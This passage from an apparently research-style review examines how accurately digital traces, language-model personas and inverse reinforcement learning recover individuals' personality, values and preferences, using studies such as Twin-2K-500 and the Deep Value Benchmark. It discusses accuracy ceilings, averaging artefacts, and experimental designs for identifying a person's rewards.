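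*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a similar model with people's Facebook friends, who filled in a personality questionnaire about them. The model's judgements correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, and the friends' judgements at 0.49. For two random people, the model's judgements would put them in the right order on a trait about 69% of the time and friends' judgements about 66%, a smaller difference than the title might suggest.

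In 2020 Clemens Stachl and colleagues extended the method to smartphones. They logged a month of calls, music, app use and movement on the phones of 624 volunteers, and predicted traits from these records about as well as other researchers had from social media.

Later work has confirmed a moderate link between people's digital traces and their personality traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* describes two meta-analyses of predictions from social media. Azucar and colleagues found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, and Marengo and Montag found an overall average of about 0.3. Traces therefore account for roughly 8 to 16% of the variation in people's trait scores.

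### Values are harder to predict than traits

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) ran the largest test on values, reported in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*. They recruited 7,633 American adults who closely matched the national population, gave them Schwartz's questionnaire, and recorded a month of each person's web browsing or phone use. For each value, they split people at the median score into a high and a low group and trained a model to tell the groups apart.

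The table shows how often the models put two people, one from each group, in the right order (50% by chance).

| What the model had to tell apart | Right order |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 90% |
| People over and under 49 | 86% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 70% |
| Higher and lower incomes | 70% |
| High and low concern with five moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty | 58–67% |
| High and low scores on Schwartz's values | About 60% |

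The best results for values were 63% for conservation and 62% for universalism. If predictions and scores both follow a bell curve, a result of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, and the trait correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 correspond to results of 63 to 68%. By this comparison, values were predicted slightly less accurately than traits.

The comparison is uneven, because Kalimeri and colleagues recorded only which sites people visited. They knew that someone had opened Wikipedia, but not whether the page was about saints or motorbikes. But richer traces have done no better. Kalimeri and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues got 56 to 61% in 2014 from the words people used on social media. They also report that Youyou and colleagues, who also tried to predict Schwartz's values from Likes, got low scores and put them in a supplement.

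Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express values only on particular occasions, often in words, while an outgoing person leaves a trail of calls and messages every day. The same act can also serve many values, as people's own reports of exercise and hobbies showed. Researchers have linked values to some consumer decisions, and purchases might seem a better source because they cost money, but few tests start from a shopping record and try to recover the shopper's values.

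### Predicting a value by guessing someone's age

Even a result of 60% may contain little information about the individual. Suppose half the users of a website are over 50, and tradition matters a great deal to 60% of them but only 40% of the younger users. A radio station that plays 1970s hits is popular with the older group: 80% of them like it, compared with 20% of the younger users. Within each age group, liking the station is unrelated to valuing tradition.

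| Group | Share who value tradition highly |
|---|---|
| Everyone who likes the station | 56% |
| Everyone who doesn't | 44% |
| Users under 50 who like it | 40% |
| Users over 50 who don't | 60% |

A model trained on these Likes will learn that fans of the station value tradition, and it will beat chance on new users. If Ana is 30 and likes the station, the model will raise its estimate of the chance that she values tradition to 56%, when the right figure is 40%. If the model inferred everyone's age perfectly from many such Likes, and nothing else about them, it would put 60% of pairs in the right order. Kalimeri and colleagues achieved about the same result for values, using traces that predicted age and gender far better than they predicted values.

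The same thing can happen with income, religion or any subculture. In the browsing study, reading the *Huffington Post* rather than Fox News was a leading sign of a person's moral outlook, but that preference also indicates their political camp. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a similar pattern on Reddit, where models that detect values in posts found strong opposition to conformity in forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy. An analyst who knows only that Ana posts in a vegan forum could guess that she dislikes conformity, but she may just be interested in the recipes.

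A fairer test would measure how much the traces add to a model that already has a person's age, sex and other demographic facts. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) did this for income among 2,623 Americans. Likes and posts alone predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, and they explained 6 to 16% of the variance beyond what social and demographic facts explained. Traces can therefore contain information about income that demographic facts don't, but this can't be assumed for values until someone has run the same comparison.

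### Language models reading people's own words

Likes and site visits are crude evidence, but a language model can read what a person wrote. This works much better when the person was writing about herself. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot's estimates of users' Big Five traits correlated with their own scores at 0.44 on average when it was instructed to find out about their personality, and at 0.13 when they had an ordinary conversation with it.

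Real chat histories also contain some information about personality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat the baseline in only some cases. In their best example, accuracy for extraversion rose by 44% relative to the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were 33%, accuracy would be about 48%. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61% at most and that the model did poorly on conscientiousness.

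The closest equivalent for values is a small study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026). Twenty people chatted for about a month with a bot that behaved like a curious friend. A language model then used the chats to answer a 57-question values questionnaire for each person. Its answers matched people's own exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Random answers would match 17% of the time and come within a point 44% of the time. But this is a weak comparison, because people don't answer at random. A program that always answered 4 would come within a point whenever someone chose 3, 4 or 5.

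Across the values, the model's scores correlated with people's own at about 0.58. Part of that correlation may come from the order of values that most people share. The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. When participants compared the model's profile with the questionnaire's without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's described them better. Even so, 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so a profile can persuade people without being very accurate.

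### Close to the average

A model can look accurate simply by describing a typical person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested for this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), using 125 Facebook users and their posts, which averaged 867 words per person. Four language models read each person's posts and answered a 60-question personality test as that person. The researchers turned the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far they were from the person's real scores. They also had the models take the test without seeing any posts.

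Here are some of the results for openness when the models answered one question at a time.

| Source of the predicted score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the scores of a large population | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, without posts | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma, a much smaller model, without posts | 0.47 |

GPT-4 did better with the posts than without them, but Gemma, given no information about the individuals, did better than both. Random draws are also easy to beat. If scores follow a bell curve, giving everyone the population average produces an error about 30% smaller than random draws do. Here that error would be roughly 0.5.

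GPT-4's error also varied with how open people were. It averaged 0.50, but was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates everyone as open-minded will be right about most of them. An assistant with this fault would serve Ana well only where she resembles other people, and it would hardly need her data to do that.

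Posts helped in some cases. With them, Llama's error for agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68, but mainly because its answers without posts were so poor. Random draws had an error of about 0.75. The most convincing gain was GPT-4's on agreeableness, where posts helped most with the least agreeable people. When the researchers gave the models each person's real trait scores, only GPT-4's answers clearly fitted people at both extremes, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Some of the failure therefore came from answering as a given kind of person, rather than from reading the posts.

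These results don't show what the best current models can do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three models were small. Di Cursi and colleagues expect that newer models may do better, but testing this would require running the same comparisons on them.

### Does a longer record help?

Di Cursi and colleagues also gave GPT-4 growing portions of the six longest sets of posts. The error fell for some people and traits, rose for others and often hardly changed. But Desmarais reports that the model trained on ChatGPT histories did best with longer histories. In the browsing study, accuracy on gender rose from about 70% to 80% as the models got data from more active users. Among the most active users, though, adding sites beyond the first 40 or so did little to improve predictions of either gender or values.

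Training may explain part of the difference. A model trained on hundreds of people's traces and their scores can learn which cues predict the scores, and more text then gives it more of those cues. The models in the Facebook test had no such training. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that models without such training agreed least with people's own scores. A longer text may also only add more information about the same part of a person's life, as with the log that covers only Ana's office. One person who chatted with the bot for a month said, "my job is just a certain part of my life".

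### Agreement with a questionnaire

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with how people describe themselves. From a perfect model, an assistant would learn what Ana would have said if the assistant had questioned her for ten minutes. That may be useful to an advertiser who can't ask her, but it doesn't show what she will do. Suppose that traces correlate at 0.22 with people's scores on a value, that the scores correlate at 0.30 with some act, and that the traces are related to the act only through the scores. The traces will then correlate with the act at 0.22 × 0.30, or about 0.07. If we use them to predict which of two random people does the act more, we will be right about 52% of the time.

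Youyou and colleagues also compared their model's personality judgements with measures outside the questionnaire. The judgements were associated with drug and alcohol use, political attitudes and physical health, in some cases more strongly than people's own trait scores were. This is the best evidence that traces contain something that self-descriptions miss. But these associations are not forecasts of later behaviour, and they may have a simple explanation. If a model rates people as careless partly because they like brands of vodka, its ratings will be related to drinking even if they are poor measures of carelessness.

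Most studies also test their models on new people but not in new circumstances. Kalimeri and colleagues trained theirs on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, using traces from the same month and the same kinds of device. This shows that the patterns hold for similar people the models haven't seen, but not whether Ana's traces would give the same score next year or after a move. A Like for an unknown band may suggest adventurous taste, then mean nothing once the band is famous. None of the studies of values described here tested the same people at a later date or on another platform, so nobody knows how far accuracy would fall.

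There are reasons to expect a model to be less accurate outside the setting where it was trained. Di Cursi and colleagues note that, on the limited evidence available, models trained on one source of data may not work reliably on another. People may also behave differently online than offline. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods* cites research in which active users of social networks showed more openness, conscientiousness and extraversion online.

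*Value Faces* comes closest to testing values across situations. Its 18 participants supplied 79 chat logs, each with a different person or group, and a language model rated the values they expressed in every conversation. The researchers built a profile of each relationship from 70% of the conversations, then used the profiles to match the remaining conversations to relationships. They were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing any results, participants also said in which relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the model 71% of the time, but they were asked only about the largest differences it had found.

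The values a model finds in someone's messages therefore depend partly on the recipient. That could be an if-then pattern like those the camp study found, but it could also reflect the topic of conversation. If Ana discusses deadlines with her manager and her aunt's illness with her mother, her work messages will suggest achievement and her family messages benevolence, even if she cares equally about both values all day. Models can also give low ratings to values that haven't come up, as they did in early trials of *Value Faces* until the researchers let them answer "no data".

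## Do language-model personas predict the person in new situations?

Persona models try to predict directly what a person would say or do in a specific situation, such as whether Ana wants to go to a particular wedding. An assistant can't determine that just by estimating from her messages how much she values tradition. Researchers mostly test persona models on survey questions whose answers the model wasn't given, though a few tests involve real money, shopping or messages.

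### Early optimism

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A language model read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. In the first version of the study, the model reproduced people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own.

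In 2025, Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, among other things. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report that personas built from these answers predicted the same people's held-back answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers on a retest.

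Neither percentage measures how much knowing about the individual improved the model's predictions. Park and colleagues have since rerun their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and added some useful comparisons.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
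| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone achieves 75% of people's own consistency. The best persona closes about two thirds of the remaining gap, so it contains a good deal of information about the individual. Its answers also matched the person's more often (73%) than they matched those of a simulation with no personal information (64%). Personas built from demographic facts matched the simulation more often than the person.

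Some of this success comes from facts about people's lives. The interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions that she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work, but this reveals little about her dispositions. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview.

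### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues ran a much harder test by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new, preregistered studies. Among the 1,784 people who took part, the researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. They put the same questions to a persona of each participant, built from all of that person's earlier answers.

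They measured accuracy by how close the persona's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, two answers can differ by at most six steps, so a persona that answers 6 when the person answers 5 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the personas' answers and the people's.

| What the persona contained | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
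|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Predictions based on hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts. The answers improved the correlation more, but it was still low, at 0.197. With that correlation, the predictions would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time.

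Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low, because most people's answers are close to the average.

| | Ana | Boris | Chen | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | None |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

Model A scores much higher on accuracy, even though it doesn't identify who wants the job most. An employer deciding whom to approach would do better with Model B, which overestimates everyone's interest but ranks all three correctly. The mega-study shows a similar split for a real outcome, people's ratings of how much they felt a lack of control. Adding their earlier answers to the demographic facts raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

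The size of a correlation also depends on how researchers calculate it. Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.73 for personality scores predicted from demographic facts alone, although the predictions were no closer to the real scores than the sample average was. Peng and colleagues explain that this earlier interview study calculated correlations across questions for each person, so a model can raise its correlation by predicting what most people have in common.

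The personas in the mega-study were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full personas' answers differed from the real people's by 0.252 on average, but from those of personas built from demographic facts by only 0.132. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises a related analysis by Florès, which found that a few profile variables predicted the personas' answers better than the people's answers. The models apparently exaggerated how closely a person's opinions follow from their profile.

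People often keep whichever option someone has already selected for them, which psychologists call a default effect. The personas showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text. A persona may therefore do well in a well-known situation without being able to predict behaviour in a new one.

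The main results came from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran six other models on Twin-2K-500 and found accuracies of 67.8 to 72.0%, with most correlations for single questions below 0.30.

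Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that newer models and richer personas helped in some respects but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needs. Their personas could reproduce the average effect of an experiment but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Shuffling the personas' answers among the participants would not change the averages.

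### What an answer contains

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) worked out how much of a person's answer a persona could at best predict and how much of that it does predict. They used Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Their method divides each answer into parts, as in this invented example on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Everyone's average | Ana, first time | Ana, second time | Ana's average difference from everyone |
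|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a carbon tax | 60 | 85 | 75 | +20 |
| Trust in strangers | 40 | 30 | 40 | −5 |
| Liking for working at home | 70 | 85 | 85 | +15 |

They first subtract the average answer to each question. Ana's support for the tax is 25 points above average the first time and 15 the second. They then separate the stable part of this difference, about 20 points, from the 5 points in either direction that are noise from things like her mood or a slip of the finger.

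Finally, they divide the stable difference into a general part and a specific part. Across the three questions, Ana answers 10 points higher than other people on average, which is the general part. On the tax she is 20 points above average, so the specific part is 10. On trust she is 5 points below average, so the specific part is −15. These figures would be rough with only two answers to each question, but data from 2,057 people on 49 questions allow a good estimate of how much each part contributes to the variance.

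| Part of people's differences from the average answer | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Stable and specific to the question | 54.8% |
| Stable and general to the person | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

No model can predict the noise, so the most any model could account for is 61.2%. The personas, which used a small version of GPT-4.1, accounted for 5.3%. They recovered about a third of the general part but only about a tenth of the specific part, which is far larger. Each person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the specific part, which means that much of what the personas missed was predictable.

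Personas predict how individuals differ only slightly, but better than chance. In the mega-study, they accounted for 4.4% of the variance in people's differences from the average. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among people 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.04%.

They also compared the personas with a program that ignores the individual and predicts the average of everyone else's answers. The program was more accurate in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500 it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the personas. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the language model had no access to other people's answers. But it shows that a score close to 90% of people's own consistency isn't evidence that a model has captured what distinguishes one person from another.

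### Questions are not situations

Like the if-then patterns in the summer-camp study, the large specific part consists of stable differences between people that a general average would miss. If Ana's answers depend mostly on the question, a general description of her won't be enough to predict them.

The comparison has several problems, though. The camp researchers followed one behaviour, such as verbal aggression, across different situations, while the survey questions concern different subjects. If Ana supports a carbon tax and distrusts strangers, she has expressed two opinions, not changed her behaviour between two situations. The specific part is about 8.5 times as large as the general part at least partly because the questions have so little in common. The general part may not correspond to a trait either, since someone who gives higher answers than other people to unrelated questions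 may simply prefer high numbers.

The survey participants also saw the same question twice, whereas no two incidents of teasing at camp were quite alike. The 58% figure therefore falls under the first grade of success, which is predicting more of the same behaviour in the same situation. As Ahn and colleagues point out, a model that stands in for someone must also answer new questions, for which it has no earlier answer from that person to use.

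A test that only asks new questions leaves the person's circumstances unchanged. Zhang and Ma came closer to testing prediction in new circumstances with a dataset that followed people through the Covid-19 pandemic. They gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events, and prompted them to answer as particular participants. This information made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 for one recent model, DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models usually recognised the dates and events, so they seem to have had the information about the situation but been unable to use it to improve their predictions.

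### The value or the surface feature?

To predict what someone will do in a new situation, a model has to identify which features of their past choices mattered to them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models identify values. It defines a deep value as something a person wants to want on reflection, which is close to this report's definition, and contrasts it with a shallow preference, such as a liking for formal language.

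They make a value and a surface feature occur together, then separate them. In one example, an invented user chooses between AI tools for analysing legal contracts.

| | Tool the user always chose | Tool the user always rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Avoids harming people | Corrects its past errors |
| Surface feature | Adapts to the user | Works the same way for everyone |

After 5, 20 or 40 such choices, the model must predict which of two tools the user will choose. One avoids harm but doesn't adapt, which matches the user's value. The other adapts but puts correcting errors first, which matches the surface feature. The researchers used 11 values, five of them from Schwartz's list, and validated the material with human participants.

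Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine fell below the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they reasoned mostly about the surface features. Telling them to follow the value raised the rate only to 33%.

Both explanations fit all the choices in the example perfectly, so the user may really have cared most about a tool that adapts, and the low score doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time. This is the identifiability problem again. Forty such choices contain no more evidence than five, and the models' scores were almost identical for every number of examples. The benchmark shows which explanation models assume when the choices fit both, and they usually assume that the surface feature matters.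 In ordinary life, the two explanations would rarely fit all of a person's choices equally well.

The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because the goal was clear. The models did well in a separate check where they were given the values each option expressed, so Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble inferring the value from the choices. But the models all date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The users were invented, so the benchmark tests one skill that value inference requires and doesn't show whether anyone has recovered a real person's values.

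If Ana's log showed her always choosing small, quiet, cheap restaurants, a model with this tendency might attribute her choices to whichever feature was easiest to see in the descriptions. If that feature was price but Ana cared about quiet, an assistant using the model might book her birthday dinner at a cheap, noisy place and discover the mistake too late to change the booking.

### Tests on what people do

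Park and colleagues included five economic games in which participants' choices could earn them real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how to split a sum of money with someone else. The table shows how far predictions were from people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 0.27 |
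| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choices two weeks apart | 0.21 |

The interviews and surveys that had improved predictions of people's opinions did not improve predictions of how they would play the games. Even with a recent model, no persona predicted clearly better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The simulated choices were too close to those that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This fits the weak link between values and actions found in other research, although five short games are a narrow sample of behaviour.

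Some researchers have begun to build personas from logs of actions instead of answers to questions. *OPeRA* (2025) presents a public dataset of real online shopping sessions. A browser plugin recorded what each shopper saw and did, and the shoppers filled in a questionnaire about themselves and gave reasons for their actions as they shopped. The task is to predict a particular shopper's next action and the reason for it. *Customer-R1* (2025) uses this dataset to train a model that reasons about a shopper's description and earlier actions, then predicts the next action.

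These datasets are much closer to a behavioural record than a survey is, and the reasons they include make them richer than an ordinary log. But predicting the next click is mostly a test of the first grade, because the shopper is still in the same shop, with the same budget and often the same purchase in mind. A model could learn to predict very well that Ana will sort kettles by price without learning whether she would do the same for a wedding present. As with surveys, the model would also need to beat a program that predicts what most shoppers do on that page.

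A convincing imitation built from someone's message history may copy their manner without their preferences. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier test, the Individual Turing Test, that compared ways of imitating a particular person from such data. Models trained further on the data were better at reproducing the person's everyday chat style, but models that looked up relevant passages were better at reproducing their opinions and preferences. Friends who judge an imitation of Ana by its jokes and spelling may therefore overestimate how well it would decide for her.

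Psychological experiments provide a third source of behaviour. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises work by Marcel Binz and colleagues, who trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted choices by people who were not in its training data, and choices in new tasks. This is good evidence that models can learn how people in general behave in new situations. In later work by the same group, however, adding a persona to an ordinary chatbot did not improve predictions for individuals. Peng and colleagues also tried basing their personas on Centaur, which did worse than GPT-4.1, though they note that their test format may not have suited it.

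None of these tests follows people into a new job, city or relationship and checks whether an old persona still predicts what they do.

### Missing information or failure to use it

A persona can fail because the material about the person lacks the necessary information, or because the model can't use the information it has. Ahn and colleagues provide a way to estimate the effect of each problem. They fitted a simple regression to the records used to build the Twin-2K-500 personas. For each question, they used other participants' answers to estimate how earlier answers relate to the answer being predicted.

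| Basis of the prediction | Share of variance in differences from the average answer | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with persona | 5.3% | 0.23 |
| Regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers | 15.4% | 0.39 |
| The person's own earlier answer to the question | 37% | 0.61 |
| Ceiling | 61.2% | 0.78 |

The records contain at least 15.4 points of information about how people differ, and the language model extracted about a third of it. Up to 46 further points of stable variance may be missing from the records, although a better method than simple regression might find some of them. Missing information could therefore be the larger problem on these questions, but the model also failed to use much of the information that was there.

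The model's accuracy depends heavily on the subject of the question. On ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the specific part. On 29 other questions, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to them were nearly as stable. This may be because the records contain more information relevant to policy views, such as people's politics and religion. The advantage may not extend to political questions in general, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others.

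The best correlations so far also seem to depend on personas containing information related to the test questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann built personas of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large survey that has run since 1984. When they expanded the personas from demographic facts to 766 answers per person, the correlation for their best model rose from 0.30 to 0.59, about three times the figure in the mega-study. But they had picked the 183 test questions at random from the same survey. Many concerned work, housing or migration, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Knowing someone's rent makes it much easier to predict the size of her flat, but not whether she would lend a friend money. The study also used only data from 2023, so it didn't test the personas on later years, when some participants' lives would have changed.

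Choosing the right information can also help, even when nothing new is added, as Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) show in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*. They predicted whether Twin-2K-500 participants would say they would buy a product at a given price. Their program used 20 people's answers about 20 products to identify the useful parts of the record. It kept two characteristics, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands, which it drew from seven survey questions. It also wrote rules for when each applied, which are a simple kind of if-then pattern. For instance, a dislike of commonplace brands counts only if a product's brand is clearly commonplace or distinctive.

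Deng and colleagues then tested the result on 30 new people and 20 new products. Accuracy rose from 57% to 62% against people's first answers, and from 56% to 63% against their second. Participants' own first and second answers matched 85% of the time. Larger models that read the whole record did no better than the small model with the selected facts. This is a modest success in predicting answers about unfamiliar products, and it shows that the original persona had failed to use information it already had. Zhang and Ma similarly found that, for personality, a selection of relevant answers worked nearly as well as the full record. But Deng and colleagues' rules apply only to shopping, and their program needed other people's answers to discover them.

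Training on other people's answers is the most reliable way to improve predictions. When Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the closest any method came to the retest figure of 79.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 72.8% without such training, about the same as a conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of data. So some of the gap that Ahn and colleagues found between language models and regression may close as models improve, at least for the social and political attitudes the survey covers.

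The benefits of training don't always carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained on answers from 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variance in people's differences from the average on those experiments, but only 0.7% on 40 new ones, compared with 1.8% for a model without that training. In two other datasets, training on participants' answers reduced how much of these individual differences the models recovered, although in one of them it made the spread of the predictions more realistic.

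An assistant could use other people's answers to predict whether Ana would buy a certain kettle or support a certain tax, since thousands of people have faced the same choices. If her mother asks to move in with her, the assistant will find plenty of data on adult children and their parents, but none from people who share Ana's history with her mother.

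## What should be observed instead of ordinary behaviour alone?

A better model can't extract information that a record doesn't contain, so researchers may have to collect different data. They could do this without asking Ana anything, by changing her circumstances, giving her specially constructed choices, noting what else she could have done, timing her decisions, or observing her in the same situation again. Each method addresses a different fault in an ordinary log.

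### Changing her circumstances

An ordinary log can't distinguish the Ana who likes quiet evenings from the one who likes rested mornings, or from the one who would love company if it didn't leave her tired. Suppose a researcher offers her a free taxi home on evenings chosen by tossing a coin. Let q be the advantage of staying in for the evening itself, and m the advantage of waking rested. If P is the share of evenings she stays in, and β is 1, then

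without the taxi: log(P/(1 − P)) = q + m

with the taxi: log(P/(1 − P)) = q

Ana stays in on 73% of ordinary evenings, so q + m = 1. If she also stays in on 73% of taxi evenings, q is 1 and m is 0, which means she likes quiet. If she stays in on half of them, q is 0 and m is 1, which means she has been staying in to protect her sleep. If she stays in on only 12%, q is −2 and m is 3, which means she prefers company but has been staying in to protect her sleep.

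The calculation assumes that her aims are the same on both kinds of evening, but they may differ. She might go out because she doesn't want to waste a free ride, or find after a few weeks that she enjoys company more than she used to. Habit could mislead the researcher in the other direction, because if she keeps turning on the television at first, she will seem to love quiet. A longer trial gives the habit time to fade, but it also gives her aims more time to change. The taxi also spares her a walk through streets she may think dangerous. To tell whether fear or tiredness had kept her at home, the researcher would need to make another offer, such as a morning off work after each evening out.

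Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a person acts in two sufficiently different environments with the same rewards, and follows the noisy-choice rule with a known β. Then at most one reward function fits both records, apart from a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect any choice. For example, with 1,000 states and five actions in each, the record from each environment leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, so there are 2,000 unknowns in total. All 5,000 rewards must be the same in both environments, which gives 5,000 equations for those unknowns.

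The spare equations let us test whether one reward function fits both records. If none does, either the person's aims changed or she doesn't choose in the way the model assumes. The taxi example has two equations and two unknowns, so testing it would require a third kind of evening. Suppose a shared taxi takes longer and leaves Ana half as tired, and that being half as tired is half as bad. If q is 0 and m is 1, she should stay in on about 62% of those evenings. If she stayed in on 90% of them, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong.

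Two environments can differ enough in theory but still be too similar in practice, because the analyst has to estimate Ana's choices from a limited number of evenings. If a slightly later bus made her only a tenth less tired, the left side of the equation would fall by m/10. The analyst would have to multiply the estimated fall by ten to find m, which would also multiply any error by ten.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied agents that always take the best action. In one example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x. Its path doesn't show whether another square, y, also attracts it, but less. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. With the right set of environments, an experimenter can work out all the rewards up to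 a constant and a unit of measurement. The unit remains unknown because multiplying every reward by ten would not change the agent's best action in any maze. Cao and colleagues can fix the unit only because they assume that the analyst knows β.

An experimenter who could rearrange the world freely would need few rounds of experiments to recover an agent's values. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each round, and they find the worst state the same way. They then let the agent choose between staying in a given state and a gamble on the best or worst one, and adjust the odds until they locate the given state's value. With 1,000 states, about 27 rounds are enough to place every state's value within 1% of the range. But each round requires knowing what the agent would do in every state. Amin and Singh call this much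 control over the environment unrealistic, and nobody could exercise it over a person's life.

No change of environment would let us distinguish Ana from a woman who wants the opposite of what Ana wants and is wrong wherever Ana is right.

### Choosing the most informative change

Some changes reveal much more than others. Suppose an analyst thinks the three Anas are equally likely and could give Ana either the taxi or a better television. If the television adds 0.5 to the value of staying in, all three Anas will stay in on 82% of evenings, and the analyst will learn nothing about which one she is. The taxi would distinguish them, because they would stay in on 73%, 50% and 12% of evenings.

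Amin and Singh turn this idea into a rule. At each step, they pick the environment that would eliminate the most remaining reward functions if the agent responded in the least informative way. They prove that choosing one step at a time needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead pick the environment in which a system acting on its current beliefs would expect to lose the most compared with one that knew the true rewards. This avoids spending effort on uncertainties that affect no decision, such as how Ana feels about opera if nobody will ever offer her a ticket.

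In one simulation, an agent heads for the nearest of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava. If the maze never changes, the agent visits the same goal every time, so the record doesn't reveal the other two. After two walks in each of three mazes chosen by the rule, the method had found all three goals and most of the lava. Random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some had no way through.

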